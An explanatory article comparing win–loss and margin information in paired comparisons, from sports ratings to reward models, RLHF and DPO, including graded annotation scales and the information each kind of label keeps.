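# Win–loss versus margin information in learning from human comparisons

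## What do win–loss and margin data record, and how does a reward model learn from them?

A paired comparison is a judgement or contest between two items, such as two football teams or two answers that an AI model has written to the same prompt. Win–loss data record only which item won. Margin data also record the size of the win, which is a points difference in sport or a person's report of how much better one answer is than the other. In sport the score is recorded anyway, and statisticians have argued for decades about whether to use it. Companies that train AI models pay people to compare answers, and must decide whether to ask them only which answer is better or also how much better it is.

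In week 14 of the 2012 American football season, the New England Patriots beat the Houston Texans 42–14. Some commentators made the Patriots favourites for the Super Bowl on the strength of that one game, as Wolfson and Koopmeiners (2015) recall in *Who's good this year?* A 21–20 win would hardly have had that effect, yet the standings would show either result as one more win for the Patriots and one more loss for the Texans. Margin data would record a difference of 28 points for one and 1 point for the other. The same distinction applies when a person compares AI answers. On one prompt, she may find the first answer much better because the second has its facts wrong. On another, she may find the first only slightly better because its layout is neater. If she is asked only which answer is better, both judgments are recorded as identical wins for the first answer.

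### Latent strength and the models built on it

Win–loss and margin records are both evidence about what statisticians call latent strength, an unobserved quality score (written s below) that a model assigns to each team or answer. The models differ in how they connect strength to results.

The Bradley–Terry model connects it to the chance of winning:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ(s_i − s_j). Equal strengths give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same number to every strength doesn't change it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the idea to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and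 the Elo ratings of chess players are closely related.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had derived a similar model in 1927 in a different way. He supposed that a judge perceives each item's strength with some random error and picks whichever item seems stronger at that moment. If the errors are normal (the bell curve), the chance that i beats j is Φ((s_i − s_j)/τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and τ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. If the errors instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar in practice.

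A linear margin model connects strength to the score itself:

margin = s_i − s_j + home advantage + noise

The online course chapter *Margin of Victory* explains the noise term: if two teams met repeatedly, their results would scatter around an expected margin. Strength is now measured in points. According to *An Empirical Study of Least Squares Ratings for USA Ultimate Frisbee* (2022), a team's rating is roughly the number of points by which it should beat an average team.

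Everson (2007) compared the final margins of 768 National Football League games with the betting market's predictions and found deviations very close to normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 13 points. With noise of this size, a team that is 6 points stronger than its opponent on neutral ground wins with probability Φ(6/13), or about 68%. The linear model with normal noise therefore reduces to Thurstone's model when only the winner is recorded. A 28-point win is a little over two standard deviations of noise, so even a 42–14 result is far from an exact measurement of the difference in strength.

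A win–loss model can also include home advantage, as an extra term inside the logistic function, and Wolfson and Koopmeiners fit both of their models this way. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* treats playing at home and being the first sample in a taste test as the same "order effect".

### Three teams by hand

An invented example shows which information each model uses from the same results. Three teams, A, B and C, play each other twice on neutral ground. A beats B 21–20 and 24–21. B beats C 42–14 and 24–12. A beats C 20–17 and then loses to C 17–24.

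Fitting Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood, the standard method, means finding strengths that make each team's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A has three wins, B two and C one. A's record mirrors C's, so we can set B's strength to 0, A's to t and C's to −t. A's expected wins are then 2σ(t) + 2σ(2t). Setting this equal to 3 gives t ≈ 0.76, so A has a 68% chance of beating B and an 82% chance of beating C.

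The linear margin model is usually fitted by least squares, which chooses the strengths that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The resulting condition is much the same as the one for wins, except that each team's predicted total point difference must equal its actual total. A's games come to 1 + 3 + 3 − 7 = 0, B's to +36 and C's to −36. If the three strengths sum to zero, each team's predicted total is six times its strength, so dividing its actual total by six gives its rating.

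| Team | Wins | Point difference | Bradley–Terry strength | Margin rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| B | 2 | +36 | 0 | +6 |
| C | 1 | −36 | −0.76 | −6 |

The two models rank different competitors first. The margin model rates B six points stronger than A, even though A beat B twice, because B beat C by large margins while A only split its games with C. With this schedule, Bradley–Terry uses only the win totals and least squares uses only the point differences, so neither ranking is a mistake.

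This shortcut works whenever every team has played every other once. *The temporalized Massey's method* (2017) shows that a team's least squares rating is then its mean point spread, averaged over all the teams. The team itself counts as zero in that average, which is why the divisor above is six and not four. For win–loss data, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) similarly reports that, on a balanced schedule, an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows draws ranks teams exactly as a table with two points for a win and one for a draw would.

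Such disagreements can also arise with other models and without football scores. *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments* (2025) gives an example of a four-player tournament in which the least squares method puts the players in the order 1, 3, 4, 2. Colley's method, which solves nearly the same equations but ignores match scores, puts them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

If B had beaten C by only one point both times in the mini-league, the Bradley–Terry fit would not change, but the margin ratings would become C +⅓, A 0 and B −⅓. C would rank first despite winning only one game in four. Margins carry more detail than wins and losses, but they also let the size of a couple of results reorder the whole ranking.

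The other feature is C's lone win over A. Without it, A would be unbeaten, and Bradley–Terry would have no finite estimate of A's strength, because raising that strength would always improve the fit. Bradley–Terry estimates are finite only if, for every way of splitting the teams into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Least squares can give a finite estimate even for an unbeaten team.

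### From teams to answers

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score answers, and the usual kind is Bradley–Terry with answers in place of teams. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the construction. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number, r. For each comparison they compute the reward gap, which is the score of the answer the person chose minus the score of the one she rejected. Bradley–Terry puts the probability of her choice at σ(reward gap), and training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. That amounts to minimising the loss

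−log σ(reward gap)

averaged over all comparisons. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2, it falls to 0.13, and if the chosen answer is behind by 2 it rises to 2.13. Pairs that the model has the wrong way round therefore pull hardest on its weights, and pairs it already separates widely hardly pull at all. Nothing in the formula refers to how strongly the person felt.

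Unlike a football team, which plays many games in a season, an answer may appear in only one comparison. If each answer had its own free strength, the fit would break down, because every chosen answer would be like an unbeaten team. A reward model avoids this by computing the score from the text with one shared set of weights, so what it learns from one pair carries over to other answers, including those nobody has compared. It can still overfit individual pairs, and Lambert says the most common practice is to make a single pass through the data to avoid this.

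Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these scores to train a language model. The language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model drifts from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not train a separate reward model. Its reward for an answer y is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that starting model. DPO applies the same −log σ loss to the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. In its basic form, it therefore also learns only from wins and losses.

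### What a graded question looks like

Many of the people who supply these comparisons also state how strongly they prefer one option. Lambert shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic, which doesn't allow a tie because it has an even number of steps.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), published by the chip company Nvidia with its full instructions, records both which response won and by how much. Three to five annotators compared two responses to each prompt, each choosing one of seven options. Six of the options rate one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. These are coded as 1, 2 or 3 if the second response wins and −1, −2 or −3 if the first wins. The seventh option, "Neither response is valid", is coded as −100.

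Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to prevent noncommittal answers and to make annotators look more closely at small differences. The last option is for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

The guidelines reserve "slightly better" for minor differences or matters of taste between responses that are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. If the two seem tied on everything else, the annotator should prefer the shorter one. "Better" applies, among other cases, when one response is clearly better but the other is still acceptable. "Much better" applies when only one response is correct, or when only one does everything the prompt asked. In the example for that grade, the prompt asked for list items marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The losing response used capitals and also claimed that exercise increases the emission of oxygen.

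These grades are ordered, but unlike points, they have no fixed numerical size. A 14-point win is twice as large as a 7-point win, but nothing in the guidelines makes "much better" three times "slightly better". The codes 1, 2 and 3 are a convenience, and doing arithmetic with them in a model adds the assumption that they reflect the relative sizes of the preferences.

Some pairs still ended in ties. To get one label per pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar annotations and rounded to a whole number. The result was 0 for 22% of the samples, typically because annotators disagreed about which response was better, and Wang and colleagues dropped those samples from training. The second response also won more often than the first, 41.6% of the time versus 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may have favoured whichever response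 they read last. The basic reward-model loss has no term for ties or for response order.

According to Lambert, the most common practice is to binarise the graded labels, which means keeping the direction of each preference and discarding its size. Some developers have changed the loss to include the size as well, but no standard method has emerged.

### Order and size

That practice wastes information if the margin helps to estimate the order or if anyone needs the margin itself.

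Massey (1997), in *Statistical Models Applied to the Rating of Sports Teams*, distinguishes a ranking, which gives only the order of the teams, from a rating, which places them on a continuous scale and also shows how far apart they are. Someone who wants only a ranking may still collect margins, because point differences might reveal the better team after fewer games. In that case, margins are useful only if they make the order more accurate. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, likewise measures only whether the order is right. It counts how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, regardless of the size of the gap. Order is also enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the top score.

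Reinforcement learning uses the size of a reward model's scores, not just their order. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to a prompt at 0, 1 and 2. A language model that always gives the middle answer gets an average reward of 1, and so does one that gives the best and worst answers half the time each. Raising the top score from 2 to 10 keeps the answers in the same order but raises the second model's average reward to 5.

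## How much more does a margin tell than a win?

For a single pair of opponents, the linear margin model gives an exact answer. In this model, δ is the true gap between them and σ is the standard deviation of the normal noise. Someone who knows σ can estimate δ from either the margin of every game or only the winner. Fisher information measures how much precision one observation adds to an estimate of an unknown quantity such as δ. After many independent games, the best estimate has a variance of about 1 divided by the total information. So if a win–loss result carries half the information of a margin, it takes two results to replace one margin.

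### One game, recorded two ways

The average of n margins estimates δ with variance σ²/n, so each margin provides information 1/σ² about δ, however uneven the teams are.

Wins take a few more steps. Let d = δ/σ, the gap measured in units of noise. As in Thurstone's model, the better team wins with probability Φ(d). Over n games, its share of wins scatters around Φ(d) with variance Φ(d)[1 − Φ(d)]/n. To get from that share back to δ, one reads the curve Φ(δ/σ) backwards. The slope of the curve is φ(d)/σ, where φ is the height of the bell curve, so a small error in the share of wins becomes an error σ/φ(d) times as large in δ. The variance of the estimate is therefore

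σ² Φ(d)[1 − Φ(d)] / (n φ(d)²)

and a single win carries information φ(d)² / (σ² Φ(d)[1 − Φ(d)]). Dividing this by the margin's 1/σ² gives the share of the information that the win alone keeps:

φ(d)² / (Φ(d)[1 − Φ(d)])

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, reach the same expression for the more general problem of estimating an average when each measurement is reported as a single bit. The table converts the expression into numbers of games, using the 13 points of noise that Everson found in American football.

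| Gap d | Gap in points | Favourite wins | Information kept by the win | Wins worth one margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 13 | 84% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 26 | 98% | 13% | 7.6 |

After 100 games between even teams, the standard error of the estimate of δ is 1.3 points using margins and 1.6 using wins. At a gap of 26 points, the error is still 1.3 using margins but rises to 3.6 using wins. These figures assume normal noise, but the pattern also holds with logistic noise, which leads to the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, a win carries 75% of the margin's information in an even match and 40% when the favourite wins 84% of the time.

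Win–loss results carry little information in a mismatch because the favourite is almost certain to win. At d = 2 the favourite loses about two games in 100. One loss in 100 games would put the estimated gap at 30 points and three would put it at 24, so the estimate depends on a couple of upsets. Margins measure the gap as precisely in a mismatch as in a close contest.

But in these contests it is already clear which team is better. Suppose two teams play five times and a forecaster picks the stronger one by either number of wins or total points. At d = 0.25, the forecaster picks the wrong team 32% of the time using wins and 29% using points. At d = 1 the figures are 3.1% and 1.3%, and at d = 2 both are below 0.02%. The extra information in a lopsided margin is mostly about how far apart the two teams are, but it can also help rank other teams. If A and B both always beat a weak team C, their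 win records against C are identical, but their margins can help show which of them is stronger.

A yes-or-no record can also do better than this if the question changes. A win shows only that the margin was above zero, which adds little when everyone expects 26 points. Recording whether the favourite won by more than 26 would bring the share back up to 64%. This is the maximum, because Kipnis and Duchi's *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no one-bit message about a normal measurement can carry more information than 2/(πσ²), and 2/π is 64%. The paper also shows that adjusting the threshold once is enough to approach this limit over many measurements. Some early answers give a rough estimate of the gap, which then serves as the threshold for the rest.

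### What coarse grades keep

A graded label falls between a win and a full margin. If a person's preference strength behaves like a margin, a grade shows which of several bins the margin fell into. Cox (1957) posed the general problem of sorting a measurement into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave numerical recommendations for normal variables. In *Optimal binning of continuous traits*, a paper on scoring dairy cattle, Wu, Rosa and colleagues (2026) calculate the proportion of variance kept by bins of equal width with an open-ended bin at each end. For a normal variable, that proportion is given by the same sum as the Fisher information about δ in an even match.

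| Grades | Best cut-points, in units of σ | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (win only) | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% |
| 5 | ±0.41, ±1.23 | 92% |
| 6 | 0, ±0.71, ±1.42 | 94% |

Most of the gain comes from the first one or two extra grades. The six-grade row has the same structure as the HelpSteer2 scale. In football terms, "slightly better" would cover wins of up to 9 points, "better" wins of up to about 18, and "much better" anything larger. With these cut-points, six grades keep about 88% of the information at d = 1. At d = 2 they keep about 62%, compared with only 13% for a win alone.

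These shares depend on sensible cut-points. Wu and colleagues also try the common practice of spreading the bins across three standard deviations either side of zero. Three grades then keep only 2.9% of the information, because nearly every observation lands in the middle bin. Four grades keep 65%, hardly more than a win alone. A three-grade scale with a tie option keeps less information than a forced choice once "about equal" covers everything within roughly 1.24σ of zero, which would make 78% of the answers in even matches ties. A label such as "much better" adds very little if people almost never use it.

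### When people misreport the size

A scoreboard shows the margin exactly, but a person who knows which answer she prefers may still rate the strength of that preference inconsistently. To model this, suppose that the size she reports contains extra normal noise with standard deviation τ, which doesn't affect the direction she reports. The reported margin then has variance σ² + τ² and carries information 1/(σ² + τ²).

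In an even match the win carries 2/(πσ²). It is the more informative of the two when

τ² > (π/2 − 1)σ²

that is, when τ exceeds about 0.76σ. The reporting noise can therefore be somewhat smaller than the noise in the judgement itself and still cancel the whole advantage of the margin. The break-even point rises in mismatches, to 1.13σ at d = 1 and 2.57σ at d = 2, because a win is a weaker competitor there.

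The result depends on the extra noise not affecting the direction. If a developer binarises a noisy numerical report, errors in the report also flip some of the directions, and the binary label carries less information than the report.

A developer can use both records, although the break-even point compares them as alternatives. At τ = 0.76σ in an even match, the win and the noisy margin each keep 64% of the information in an exact margin, and together they keep about 79%. If the model of both records is correct, adding the second record can't reduce the information, because the model weights the margin according to its noise. The developer must know τ or have enough data to estimate it.

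### Asking for comparisons or for numbers

Reducing a margin to a win or loss can't add information, because no calculation on data can add information about the unknown quantity behind it (the data processing inequality). Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that this doesn't settle whether to ask people for scores or comparisons, because people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. In six of their seven crowdsourcing tasks, direct comparisons contained fewer errors than comparisons derived from people's scores.

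Shah and colleagues compare win–loss answers with numerical scores for single items. They assume normal noise with a known standard deviation, σ for comparisons and σ_c for scores. The strengths of the m items sum to zero, and each lies between −B and B. The experimenter fixes the design in advance and spreads n answers evenly over all the pairs, or over all the items, with n large. For scores, the best possible estimator then has a worst-case squared error of σ_c² m/n per item, on average. For comparisons, the error is σ² m/n times a factor that depends only on B and σ. They prove a similar result for reported differences between two items, which are true margins, and that error also shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

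So collecting more answers or adding more items doesn't by itself favour either method. The choice depends on the two noise levels and on how far apart the items may be. The proofs bound the factor for comparisons only very loosely. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, gives explicit constants. If the largest strength equals the noise (B = σ), they place the factor between about 0.00002 and 10,000, a range too wide to help a developer choose a question format. For nearly even pairs, the Fisher information calculation shows that asking for a winner beats asking for a margin if the variance of the margin's noise is more than 1.57 times that of the comparison's.

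*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under two assumptions, graded labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity than binary ones. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise, and a lower value gives a tighter bound on the error on new data, though not necessarily a smaller error. The first assumption is that, when each grade is coded as a number from 0 to 1, the average grade for every pair of answers equals the true probability that a random person prefers the first answer. The second is that the loss is linear in the label, up to a constant, as the usual reward-model loss is.

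Suppose 80% of people prefer the first of two answers. A binary label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. With a tie option coded as 0.5, the labels could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, so the model learns the same target, but the variance falls to 0.06.

The assumption about averages is demanding. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that answer, which asks them to predict other people's preferences rather than report how strongly they feel. The theorem also does not cover binarised grades. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first answer and annotators use only "slightly better" (0.75) and "slightly worse" (0.25). For the labels to average 0.6, 70% of them must be "slightly better". Binarising them would then teach the model that 70% of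 people prefer the first answer.

Liu and colleagues tested the theorem on grades they generated from an existing reward model's scores, which ensured that the labels met the assumption. A small Llama model trained on binary labels reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five. On held-out data from the training set, all versions scored between 93% and 94%.

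### When adding up grades makes a ranking worse

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *When Less Is More*, prove a result in the other direction: throwing away the size of each preference can make a ranking more accurate. Their grades run from −K to K, with no zero and so no ties. The probability of grade k is proportional to

exp(g(sign(k) × gap) + h(|k|))

where g is an increasing function, symmetric about zero, that links the gap in strength to the direction of the result. The function h sets how common each size is. Users compare every pair L times, and the ranking method is plain counting. It adds up each item's grades, or, after binarising, its wins minus its losses. As L grows without limit, the expected share of wrongly ordered pairs becomes vanishingly small for the binarised data relative to the graded data, provided that more than one size of grade occurs.

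The formula makes the strong assumption that, once the winner is known, the size of the win does not depend on the gap between the items. The gap appears only in the first term, which depends on which item won and not by how much. Given the winner, a landslide is exactly as likely between near-equals as between the best item and the worst. The sizes are therefore noise, and a statistician fitting this model by maximum likelihood would automatically ignore them. The theorem shows that adding this noise to the win count does harm.

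The harm is limited. If the sizes 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, Xu and colleagues' formulas imply that seven graded comparisons are worth about six binary ones in a close contest. In the worst case for three sizes, where the middle one is never used, four graded comparisons are worth three binary ones. The harm grows with the number of grades and with the gap between the items. Under the normal margin model, however, adding up margins beats counting wins by 1.57 to 1 in close contests, because large margins are more common in that model when the gap is large.

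Xu and colleagues motivate their model with basketball scores, film ratings and AI-graded answers, and in all three, large differences are rarer than small ones. This pattern doesn't distinguish their model from one with normally distributed margins, which also produces few large wins, but more of them when the competitors are unevenly matched. Testing Xu and colleagues' assumption would require checking whether the typical size of a win changes with the gap between the competitors.

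They also tested win counting on the film ratings. For each pair of popular films, they used 70% of the users' rating differences to pick a favourite, then checked how often the remaining users preferred that film. Counting wins predicted better than adding rating differences, and the advantage was highly significant. But the test scored only which film each user preferred, not by how much. If most people slightly prefer one film and a minority strongly prefer the other, the two methods will produce different favourites even with unlimited data, and this test will favour the win count. The result is good evidence for predicting the majority's choice, but a developer who cares about the average strength of preference would want a different test.

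### When the noise has the wrong shape

The 64% figure also depends on the noise being normal, and real margins can include occasional extreme results. Suppose that in one game in 20, the noise has five times its usual standard deviation, σ. For evenly matched teams, averaging the margins then has a variance of 2.2σ² per game. An estimate from wins has a variance of 1.70σ², up only slightly from 1.57σ² without the extreme games, because a 60-point result still counts as just one win, while it can move an average margin a long way.

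The Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, is a more extreme case. Kipnis and Duchi's formula implies that in an exactly even match with Laplace noise, the win keeps all the information in the margin, while simple averaging of the margins uses only half of it. Averaging is better again once the gap exceeds about 0.29 standard deviations. Margins can still be useful in close contests if the method is designed for heavy tails and gives extreme results less weight.

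Noise that grows with the gap causes a different problem, because least squares gives every game the same weight. Suppose A and B are close and play once, with noise of 13 points. Each also plays C, which is far weaker, and those games have noise of 26 points. To estimate the difference between A and B, least squares gives two-thirds of the weight to their own game and one-third to the difference between their results against C. The standard error is 15 points. Ignoring C would give 13, so the extra margins make the estimate worse here. Weighting each game by its precision would reduce the standard error to about 12.3.

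This problem can affect wins too. If C is 26 points weaker than A and the noise in their games is also 26 points, A wins 84% of the time. A win–loss model that assumes 13 points of noise everywhere would estimate the gap at 13 points, half its true size, but still rank A above C.

With human ratings, even the scale may be unknown, since one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 4. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that scores of single items can still contain usable information beyond their order, though many researchers have concluded otherwise. In their simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, and each may distort the scale in any way that keeps better items above worse ones. Since nobody scores both items, rankings contain no information, and a guess is right half the time. Wang and Shah's method picks the higher-scored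 item with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the difference between the scores.

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.8 and the worse one 0.7, and a strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.2. The better item leads by 0.6 if the lenient reviewer scores it and the strict reviewer scores the other, and trails by 0.4 if they swap. The method favors the higher-scoring item more strongly in the first case, where that item is the better one, than in the second, where it is the worse one. With one of the formulas Wang and Shah suggest, the method picks the better item 52% of the time. They also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee better odds than guessing. The gain is small, and they limit the result to careful evaluations such as peer review, because in quick crowdsourced tasks people's scores may not agree with their own rankings.

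## Can win–loss data show which improvements matter most?

A developer who records only wins can make up for the missing margins by collecting more comparisons, as long as the weaker answer sometimes wins. If judges always pick the better answer, however small its lead, more comparisons don't show how large that lead is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that in this case no amount of win–loss data lets a developer always choose the best model.

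### A medical error against two points of style

Their example has two models and three prompts. On the first prompt, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes. On the other two, model B's answers have slightly better spelling and style. Suppose avoiding the medical error is worth 100 to the developer and the better spelling and style are worth 0.2 on each prompt. Model A is better by 99.6 in total, but the win–loss record shows model B ahead by two prompts to one.

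The proof uses only two prompts and two models. One model is better on the first prompt, and the other is better on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so their labels are identical, but they disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Any algorithm that uses only these labels must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. This holds for any number of comparisons and any training loss, so the result covers DPO as well as ordinary reward models.

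The problem arises only if the developer has to accept worse answers on some prompts to get better answers on others. If she could improve every answer separately, she would take the winner on each prompt and never need to know how much better it was. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run to show that training does involve trade-offs. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those pairs may have been mislabelled or have drifted by chance, so the figure only suggests how common real trade-offs are.

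A developer can also supply the weights herself, for instance by deciding that medical prompts count fifty times as much as requests for poems. The theorem does not apply in that case, because her weights add a judgement of size that does not come from the comparisons.

### Reading size from disagreement

Real choices are noisy, and a defender of win–loss data can argue that the noise carries the information about margins that the theorem leaves out. Under Bradley–Terry, if a share p of choices favour one answer, the gap in latent strength is log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose people choose the medical correction 95% of the time and each stylistic improvement 62% of the time. The gaps are then about 3, 0.5 and 0.5, so model A comes out ahead after all.

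The argument is sound under its assumptions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies people comparing stretches of behaviour by agents that act in a series of steps. If the comparisons are unlimited and have Bradley–Terry noise of a known scale, the choices determine the reward for every possible step. Without noise, they determine only how the stretches rank. A judge who sometimes errs therefore gives more information about the size of reward differences than one who never does. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times.

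Without an assumption about the noise, choice frequencies may not even show which option is better. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that someone can choose x over y most of the time and still value y more on average. Suppose x seems better by 1 on 70% of occasions and worse by 4 on the other 30%. The person chooses x 70% of the time, although y is better by 0.5 on average. Bradley–Terry rules out such cases by assuming symmetric noise.

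Bradley–Terry also assumes that one unit of strength means the same thing on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling mistake with replacing dangerous health advice. Almost everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the improvements as equally large. If only a doctor would notice the dangerous advice, lay judges might split 55–45, and replacing it would look like a smaller improvement than the spelling fix. Win frequencies measure how easily people can tell which answer is better, which need not match how much the improvement matters.

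Even when the noise model is right, near-unanimous choices are a poor guide to how much better one option is, and small errors in their estimated probabilities can cause large errors in other predictions. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024), the data show i beating k 99% of the time and k beating j 2% of the time. One trained model puts the first probability at 98.01%, and another puts it at 99.99%. The first model then predicts that i beats j 50% of the time. The second predicts 99.5% by the Bradley–Terry formula, although the paper prints 96%.

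Most preference datasets contain just one label for each pair, which can't show how often one answer would beat the other. A reward model can still estimate from similar pairs how often, say, answers without typos beat answers with them, but that estimate pools different prompts and people. It measures how consistently typo-free answers win, and they can win very consistently even if their advantage is small.

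### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers directly how much better one answer was than another. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labeling experience, judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. For each pair, the labeler picked the better answer and entered the most they would happily pay to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels measured the improvement against a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The labelers reported that the extra question made each item take about 6–10% longer.

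Two examples drawn at random from the high and low payments look sensible. A labeler valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The other payment was 0.13, for a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family".

Grades have no fixed size. Stating preferences in dollars is meant to solve this, since $5 is worth five times $1. If the payments are exact and cover every prompt and answer, fitting rewards to them by least squares recovers the best model. Whitfill and Slocum do this with a version of DPO they call CDPO. It trains the difference in reward between two answers towards the stated payment, while ordinary DPO uses only which answer was preferred.

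On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the payments was 56% lower than DPO's. The payments therefore seem to contain information that DPO's rewards lack, but the test favours CDPO because it was trained on payments. Squared error also penalises reward gaps that are on the wrong scale. For example, if a model's reward gaps were as spread out as the payments but unrelated to them, replacing every gap with zero would halve the error without adding any information.

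Bradley–Terry assumes logistic noise when people compare the same pair repeatedly, but it doesn't restrict how gaps vary from one pair to another. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments contradict the model because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, but that difference in shape is compatible with the model.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeler could say which model she preferred overall. In this set-up, DPO amounts to counting the prompts each model wins, and CDPO amounts to adding up the payments. Over 401 trials, CDPO chose the labeler's preferred model 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials. The reported percentages imply that CDPO alone was right in 32 of these, DPO alone was right in 4, and the labeler was indifferent in the other 12.

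This is the best evidence in the paper, but it also suggests that the theorem's practical importance is limited, because counting wins still gave the right model five times out of six. The result may somewhat overstate CDPO's advantage. The labelers had already entered their payments when they judged the whole models, and a wish to be consistent would favour CDPO. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

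The second experiment replaced the labelers with a reward model and treated its scores as the truth. CDPO received the exact difference in score for each pair, and DPO received only its sign. Both methods trained the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. CDPO improved the average score by 50% more than DPO did, and it scored higher after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that CDPO would still outperform DPO with a tenth as much data. The step counts support at most a sevenfold reduction in data, and only when the labels give the score differences without error.

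The third experiment trained the same model on the human payments.

| Held-out pairs ranked correctly | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

CDPO was no better at picking winners overall, but it did better on the pairs with large payments, as it was trained to do. On Claude's ratings, which are a more independent check, the gain is 3 points. The paper gives no standard errors for these results, and most of them are close to chance. The two figures for style are exactly six-ninths and five-ninths, which suggests a very small sample. The results also depend heavily on β, the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. With β at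 0.01 instead of 0.1, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%. With β at 0.25, both ranked only 34% correctly.

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% of the time and DPO 3.8%. This test doesn't use the payments, so it avoids the circularity, but both win rates are low. On tests of knowledge and reasoning such as MMLU, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

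Nobody paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of earlier studies to argue that stated and real payments are usually similar. *PRISM-X* (2026) gave participants a reason to state their true value. They named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI assistants, and the experimenters picked one assistant at random and compared the bid for it with a cost price that the bid couldn't affect. A participant who bid too low could miss a subscription she wanted, and one who bid too high could pay more than it was worth to her. Asking about a whole assistant is also closer to the developer's choice between models than asking about one answer.

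Even if the labelers state their payments honestly, those payments may not match the developer's preferences, which are what the theorem concerns. They reflect what five labelers would spend on answers to other people's questions. A healthy student, for example, might pay little to have wrong advice about a heart drug corrected. Agreement between the labelers on a small separate set was only about 67%. To make their payments comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's values by their standard deviation, which assumes that all five care equally strongly on average.

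### When the choices come from many people

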